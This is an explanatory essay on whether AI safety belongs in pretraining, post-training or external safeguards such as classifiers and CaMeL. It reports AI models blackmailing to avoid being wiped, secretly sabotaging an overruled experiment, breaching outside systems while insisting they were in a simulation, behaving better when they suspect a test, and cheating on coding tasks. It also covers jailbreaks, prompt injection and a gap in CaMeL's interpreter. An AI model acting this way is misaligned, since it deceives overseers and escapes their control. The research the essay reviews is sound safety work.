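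The early training also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The team fine-tuned all four models on poor medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and every one became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model that had earlier been trained on aligned examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

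It is unclear how much the 34% and 9% figures show about later training. The pretraining documents dealt with the same risks as the test, such as deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Tice and colleagues say that this mismatch complicates any comparison of the two stages. Their post-training was also simple by current standards and included no reinforcement learning. On the same test with the same prompt, OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time. OLMo 2 differs from their model in many ways, but its result shows that a model can score low without pretraining documents like theirs.

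The test is also limited, because a model that picks the right action from a pair of descriptions might still act differently during a long task with real tools. The content of the documents matters too. Stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, helped much less than documents about the situations in the test. The stories may have been too different from those situations for a model of this size to generalize from them.

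### How early is early enough?

Starting again from the beginning costs a developer far more than adding a short stage to an existing base model, so Tice and colleagues varied when models were trained on the aligned examples. One model got them throughout, another only during midtraining, and another only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, with half of those tokens coming from aligned examples. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

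| When the aligned examples came | Tokens of aligned examples | Base model | After post-training, no prompt | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Base models did better when the examples came later in training, perhaps because they had been trained on them more recently. After post-training, models trained on the examples throughout did slightly better than those given the extra stage, at 13.2% against 15.2%, but that difference is about the size of the measurement uncertainty. With the prompt, there was practically no difference. The extra stage used less than a tenth of the aligned text, on a model already trained on 550 billion tokens of unmodified material,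 so in this test retrofitting worked almost as well as starting at the beginning.

The midtraining result is harder to understand because that model trained on the same amount of aligned text as the one with the extra stage, and did so earlier, but kept much less of the benefit after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for several such patterns.

Sam and colleagues asked the same question about SafeLM's methods. They trained three models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, starting the interventions at 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through. A fourth model, labeled 100%, never received the interventions. Each model trained only on safe text until its interventions began.

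The best time to start the safety interventions depended on how the model generated its answers. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining usually gave the safest results. With ordinary generation, which here meant picking each token at random from the ten most likely, base models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After benign fine-tuning, models were safest when the interventions had begun at about 20%.

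Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam works better with longer exposure because the model learns a more reliable link between the warning token and harmful text. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly inside the networks if the tokens had been there from the start. Without SafeBeam, they suggest, a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, so that safety training can build on them. Both ideas are hypotheses, and one result doesn't fit neatly. When a program searched for strings of characters to break the models, those using SafeBeam resisted best if the interventions had begun after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

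Models that started on safety material earlier also trained on more of it in total. However, the models that started immediately did not do best on every test, which suggests that quantity was not all that mattered. The experiment provides little evidence about retrofitting safety, because even the models that started late had not been trained on harmful material beforehand, unlike a base model trained on the ordinary web.

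Minder and colleagues came closer to that position in August 2026, with a better-controlled comparison. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging the content by a written constitution. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining, and another on ordinary text with the same comments added only in the final stage. Both models trained on the same tokens in total, so only the timing differed.

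The late start was as good as the early one, or slightly better, for resisting harmful requests, but the early start was clearly better for values. One test used dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. In models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the early start lowered the share of risky choices by 19 percentage points more than the late start did. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model, like the models without any comments, favoured learning and creativity.

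This agrees with Tice's finding that midtraining alone left a weaker effect after post-training. Minder and colleagues didn't test the kind of extra stage that worked well for Tice. Tice's documents were also much closer to the test questions than Minder's comments were to the dilemmas. A late addition may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, but the model may need longer exposure to apply its values in unfamiliar ones. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two kinds of text directly.

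The claim that safety must be present from the first token therefore has support only for some purposes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can start late, and in Sam's experiments a delay even helped under ordinary generation. The best evidence for starting at the first token concerns values, and it comes from a single research group.

### Early training still depends on what comes later

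Pretraining for safety can also have almost no effect if post-training doesn't match it. Minder and colleagues post-trained on conversations in which the assistant uses the same reflective style as the comments. When they kept the questions but substituted ordinary answers, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared, because nothing connected the values the model had learned with the assistant.

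*Beyond Safe Data* reports an even clearer case, from models with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers gave the model the beginnings of harmful answers and counted how often it continued them. With no reflections in pretraining or post-training, it did so 64% of the time. With reflections only in pretraining, the figure was 65%. Reflections only in post-training brought it down to 18%, and reflections at both stages to 7%. Reflections in post-training accounted for most of the reduction, and adding them in pretraining more than halved the failures that remained.

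Results conflict on whether this extra benefit grows or shrinks in larger models. This matters because the largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and the leading commercial ones are far bigger. In Minder's dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model with less training to 19 in a larger model with more. *Beyond Safe Data* compared how well models of four sizes recognised harmful text. Those that had learned the reflections only in post-training improved rapidly with size, though they never quite caught up with those that had started earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* suggests that for larger models, it may be enough to put the reflections in the later part of pretraining.

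## The case that training after pretraining is enough

If early safety work has little effect without the right post-training, developers might do better to focus on post-training. Most already do, in large part because it is faster.

A team that changes the pretraining text has to decide in advance which failures to prevent, and learns whether it chose well only after a long and expensive run. A team working on a finished base model can see what goes wrong, write training data for that problem, and test the result. Post-training Olmo 3 took nine days, including repeated runs. When another failure turns up after release, the team can repeat the process. Anthropic has automated some of this work with A3, an AI agent that corrects safety failures by fine-tuning, with very little human involvement.

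Supporters also dispute that later training is shallow. A method can look weak because the training data were poor. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests.

### Why Claude 4 chose blackmail

Claude 4, from 2025, was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training. In one test, set in a fictional company, the model handles email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

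Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools such as email on its own. They suggest that, in a situation unlike anything in that data, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. It then followed the patterns of AI behaviour it had learned in pretraining, where much of the text about AI was science fiction.

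To test this, the team changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as Claude more than as an AI in general. The team also found that further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, even in a model that had not been trained on the new safety data, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused the problem.

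This diagnosis is close to Tice's idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, but Kutasov's team looked for the remedy in later training.

### Teaching the reasons

The team first tried training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these had surprisingly little effect.

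They then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every example, but now it also discussed why.

The most efficient data consisted of dialogues in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, which made it quite different from the tests. In one dialogue, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier accident, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions on three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

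| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Olmo 3's pretraining used about two million times as much text as the advice dialogues. Such a small dataset is easy to revise, and the revisions mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the dialogues, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no new data. Researchers who had tried only that version might have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't work.

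Training a model on dilemmas like those in a test can also make its score misleading. The models trained on the largest set of dilemmas and on the advice dialogues scored about the same on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on dilemmas like the ones in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on the dilemmas.

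Kutasov's team also tried to change the model's expectations directly. It generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories in which AI characters behave well. The team trained a base model on these and then gave it a little ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures are for the blackmail test alone, so they aren't comparable with the table. The stories were not about blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly.

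To see whether the effect would last, the team trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Commercial models also go through extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a model may find that cheating earns rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged it.

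Anthropic has used these techniques in every commercial model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the misalignment tests. The company also changed other parts of its training over the same period, so the score can't all be due to the new data.

### Model spec midtraining

Any set of examples is consistent with more than one lesson. A model that has seen an assistant refuse to blackmail someone by email might learn that coercion is wrong, or only that blackmail by email is wrong. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which lesson the model learns. Before fine-tuning models on examples, they trained them on synthetic documents about a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why.

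The team demonstrated the idea with chats in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. A model trained on such chats might learn to value affordable things, or American things, or only certain cheeses. The team wrote two specs that explained the same preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. It trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The documents determined what each copy learned from those chats. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

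To study misalignment, the researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After the document training, they fine-tuned the models on single questions and answers that followed the spec. They then tested the models in a much more complicated scenario, where the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has the chance to leak secrets or put an employee in danger.

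They compared their method with one based on deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model on examples of reasoning through a written safety policy before answering. *PRISM* (2025), which proposes a different approach, credits deliberative alignment with reducing needless refusals and making models harder to manipulate. It also notes that a model's reasoning can lead to a bad answer if the policy is incomplete.

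On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, document training followed by fine-tuning reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5%. On the newer Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7%. With the deliberative-alignment baseline, the rates were 48% on Qwen2.5-32B and 14% on Qwen3-32B. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this baseline because it included only the supervised stage of Guan's method, without the reinforcement learning that normally follows.

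The advantage also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, models with the document training needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning alone also came close to zero when it included enough examples of written reasoning. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference. Document training may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, which would matter less to a company that can produce millions of them.

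The content of the spec also mattered. When it contained rules without explanations, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. This fits Kutasov's finding that demonstrations work better when the assistant explains itself.

### Is document training a retrofit?

People who want safety to start in pretraining could argue that many of these results support their view, because document training works by changing what the model learned during pretraining.

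It is still a retrofit, though, and a small one. Kutasov's largest collection of documents had a little over 300 million tokens, about one twenty-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. In the Qwen experiments, the models trained on the documents were already finished assistants. Tice's extra stage at the end of training is similar.

The results are harder to reconcile with the view that example conversations are all a developer needs. Even on that point the evidence is mixed, because Kutasov's advice dialogues were ordinary conversations and worked very well without any documents.

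Training on new documents also doesn't erase what the model learned from the old ones. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and they found the same gap in Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character the documents describe.

### Results from other laboratories

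OpenAI has the best result without any document training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risk. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

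The improvement came from the new rewards. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked. Another model received the new rewards only in conversations about health, yet it improved on 17 of 19 other tests. Some of these were programming tasks with no honest solution, where the model avoided cheating 40% of the time, up from 14%. Good behaviour spread from one subject to others, somewhat like emergent misalignment in reverse.

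Google DeepMind tried both kinds of training on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Fine-tuning on advice dialogues improved behaviour on all four of its safety tests, including one in which a simulated patient tries to get an AI therapist to confirm his delusions. Document training helped on most tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the values from the documents but did not act on them in conversation.

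The team also learned that individually good examples can easily teach a model the wrong behavior. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote reasonable examples of this. But the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Two other studies are less favourable to document training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One version trained on stories of aligned AI, another on stories of misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training. On Tice's own questions, the version trained on aligned stories still did best and the one trained on misaligned stories did worst. But when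 the models were tested as agents, their average scores were about the same, and in most of the chat tests it made little difference whether the stories were about aligned or misaligned AI. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran an experiment similar to the cheese experiment but larger, with models of up to 110 billion weights. The model assigns crews to trading ships in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, and on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter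 only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues described seven rules in the documents but demonstrated only five of them in fine-tuning. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents describing them. This is a real gain, but the model was still far from reliable. The researchers note that AI companies' internal methods may work better than the published ones they copied.

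These results agree with Kutasov that failures often come from the data. They also show how hard such failures are to avoid, because a developer with millions of training examples can't easily be sure that fewer than 2% of them teach the wrong thing. Document training seems to help most when the later training has the same aim. Anthropic's reinforcement learning did, while OpenAI's was about other things, which may be why the two companies saw such different effects.

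### How current models behave

Anthropic's recent models have largely stopped failing the original blackmail tests, so researchers have looked for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from six developers in new fictional situations. In one, managers overrule an AI research assistant that has objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other eleven models did anything similar, and only once. Most of the eleven sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

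Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adapted this one for a few of the models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. But the figures suggest that post-training can nearly eliminate a known failure while leaving others that nobody has tested for.

### Whether models recognise the tests

The main objection to all these scores is that a model may behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. In the 2025 study that introduced the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, and more when it stated that the situation was real. Safety training could make the problem worse by teaching a model what tests look like. OpenAI raises the same possibility about document training.

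Defenders of later training have several replies. The models in Kutasov's experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it, though they might still have found it artificial. Some tests now use real material, such as an OpenAI test in which the model continues ChatGPT conversations that tend to lead to deception, with identifying details removed. Suspicion also doesn't always produce good behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. And if models do recognise tests, the results for safety pretraining are just as doubtful, so test recognition is no reason to start earlier.

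Events in 2026 made the objection harder to dismiss. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a configuration error let Claude models reach the real internet during security exercises, and they gained access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 kept repeating this despite strong evidence against it, and in later experiments it carried on even when researchers made the evidence clearer. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with its task. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In its next system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

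The aftermath of the incidents gives some support to the argument from speed. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. But Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 six days before it disclosed the first incidents, so the lower rate was probably not a direct response to them. The 30% is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that the situation was simulated, which this time was true.

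Fast correction also depends on someone noticing the failure. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

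## The case that guarantees must come from outside the network

Every result so far for pretraining and post-training has been a failure rate. Better training may lower that rate, but no training method comes with a proof that it is zero on untested requests. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees outside the network. Some of them put safeguards around an ordinary model, while others want a different kind of system, designed so that people can prove its properties.

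### What a model cannot know about its own use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even a perfectly trained model could not prevent most misuse, because it lacks the necessary information. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, and the model has no access to the attachment, which does the harm. To be sure of not helping, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, even for people with honest reasons.

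Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. The main defences against phishing, for example, would be email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts, since hundreds of queries reveal more about a person's intentions than any single one. This is close to ordinary safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, that context includes road layout, speed limits and weather.

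Narayanan and Kapoor state several limits to their argument. It is mainly about misuse, and it doesn't cover material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful regardless of how it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction and holds that some safety measures belong in the model.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is out of date. They pointed out that would-be bioterrorists could already find the relevant information online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic now judges that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that no other source offers. Still, the company relies heavily on safeguards outside the model to prevent this, much as the two recommended.

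### Classifiers that watch the conversation

The best-documented safeguards of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful exchanges. To train them, the company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules about what is allowed. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but not making certain chemical weapons. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden text, and the classifiers learn from those.

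Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the system, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. But because it used separate classifiers for requests and answers, attackers could get past it by splitting up or disguising harmful material. Some of these attacks also damaged the model's abilities, lowering its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

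In the new version, a single classifier reads the request and the answer together. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. False alarms at this stage are acceptable, because they lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. The first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside Claude as Claude processes the conversation, so this safeguard is not entirely outside the network. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing.

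| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests due to the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks that testers found | 1 | 0 |

A universal jailbreak is a method that works for many different requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first version's costs had limited its use in products. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability.

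These refusal rates are for a narrow set of forbidden subjects. Fable 5 needed much broader protection, and Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, without needing to retrain Fable itself. In tests, about 85% fewer biology conversations fell back to a weaker model.

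A classifier that reads only the conversation lacks the same context as the model in the phishing example. Checking who the user is, as Anthropic does before granting access to Mythos, can supply some of it. As with SafeBeam, all of this works only while the developer controls the weights.

### The directive against Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government tested how much people would rely on such safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department wrote to the company requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone.

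According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

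The government gave its reasons mostly in legal terms. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

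An unnamed senior official was blunter in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's response to the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic disputed that account. The article also reports that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, which conflicts with Anthropic's description. Anthropic is more specific, naming the models that reproduced the result, but it also has the most to lose.

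On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he mentioned a new evaluation of "diversion risks" but didn't explain what had changed. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine programming. It is still unsettled whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

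The episode supports the case for outside safeguards in one respect, because Anthropic closed the reported gap in under three weeks without training a new model. But it also showed that there was no agreed standard for those safeguards. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make the serious ones slow and costly. The government acted on a report of one bypass. Because nobody had stated beforehand exactly what the safeguards had to prevent, the two sides had no way to settle whether the safeguards had failed. Anthropic has since changed what it allows. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version lets users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them.

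Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to find. This would help people discuss failures, but a classifier is also a trained network, so it still offers a success rate rather than a guarantee. The programmer Simon Willison considers that inadequate for security. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he calls 99% "a failing grade" because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

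### CaMeL, one email at a time

Willison's concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it obey only the user. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model doing so. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

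Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model reads the request, but never the email. It writes a short plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```python
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting.")
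```

The interpreter then carries out the plan:

1. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which can read text but can't use any tools. That model has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted label, because it came from the email.
3. Before sending anything, it checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user or refuse.

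Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and its plan has no step for forwarding the inbox. The instruction may control the quarantined model's output completely, but that model can't send anything. The worst it can do is return the stranger's address in place of Bob's, which the policy is meant to catch. The attacker can't change the subject or body of the reminder either, because the privileged model fixed both in the plan.

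CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this holds only if the quarantined model doesn't control which steps the program takes. It also notes that separating the two models doesn't by itself protect the data passed between steps. That protection depends on the labels and on the policies someone has written.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes the point about labels for designs of this kind. In its model, changing data labeled untrusted cannot change any value that the program tests as trusted. This resembles the information-flow analysis on SHOLIS, except that CaMeL tracks the flow while the program runs.

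Several kinds of failure fall outside the guarantee. A summary of the email may repeat the attacker's lies, and the privileged model may misunderstand the user's request and write a bad plan. The guarantee also doesn't cover a user who wants to do harm, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted.

The program that enforces the labels can also have faults. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges a gap that other researchers had found in the original interpreter. For example, a plan might mark a bill as "not urgent" and then change the mark if an email contains the word "overdue". If the word is missing, the mark doesn't change and may keep its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email. A better interpreter could close this gap, and fixing ordinary code is a more familiar kind of repair than retraining a network and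 hoping the behaviour generalises.

Relying on people is a harder problem. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who has to approve every unknown address may soon approve them all without looking. CaMeL's developers say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

Still, CaMeL comes closer than anything else here to a dependable retrofit. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how either model was trained, so a developer can replace both models without losing it. Engineers have similarly placed verified kernels under old software.

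### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, but some rules apply to a whole sequence of actions, such as a security team's rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete plan before any of it runs.

Their program translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every state the plan can reach and every step between those states. It writes the rule in temporal logic, which can express claims such as "in every state, if the computer is disconnected, approval exists". A program called a model checker then examines every path through the map. If a path leads to disconnection without approval, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan, perhaps by adding a request for approval.

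Loops are hard to check because the number of repetitions may not be known in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues' map allows any number of repetitions, including some that could never happen. The checker may therefore reject a safe plan, but this simplification doesn't cause it to miss a violation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version of the same idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They want developers of powerful AI to have three things:

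- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to outside checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

CaMeLoT has small counterparts of all three in its finite-state machine, temporal rule and model checker. But its "world" contains only a short program and the tools the program calls, while Dalrymple and colleagues want theirs to include physical and perhaps social consequences.

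For example, an AI might control the flow of power through an electricity grid. The world model would contain equations for how current heats the lines, with ranges for demand and weather. The specification might limit the chance of any line overheating to one in a million per year. The AI proposes a control program together with a proof that the program stays within this limit, and the verifier accepts or rejects the proof. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may be very hard. The AI can be of any size and impossible to interpret, because nobody has to trust it. The approach therefore doesn't need a proof about the AI's own neural network, which is what research on certified neural networks aims to provide.

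Dalrymple and colleagues describe verifiers of different strengths. The weakest only run tests, stronger ones might establish a limit on the probability of harm, and the strongest have a complete formal proof.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, backed the idea with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up. The plan was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that checks other AI systems' decisions before they take effect, starting in fields such as energy, where engineers already have good models. The work includes languages for writing world models and specifications, and tools for people and AI systems to work on them together.

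### Scientist AI

Bengio thinks the danger comes from training AI systems to pursue goals in the world, and wants to build a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. He and his colleagues set out this proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in the same year he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

A Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. An ordinary base model imitates text, but a Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and that person may have been mistaken or lying. This approach builds safety in from the start, since both the training objective and the structure differ from those of today's models.

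Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. It is hard to decide whether to allow an action when theories disagree about that chance. Suppose a theory with 80% probability predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, another with 19% probability predicts 2%, and a third with 1% probability predicts 60%. The weighted average is about 1.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action.

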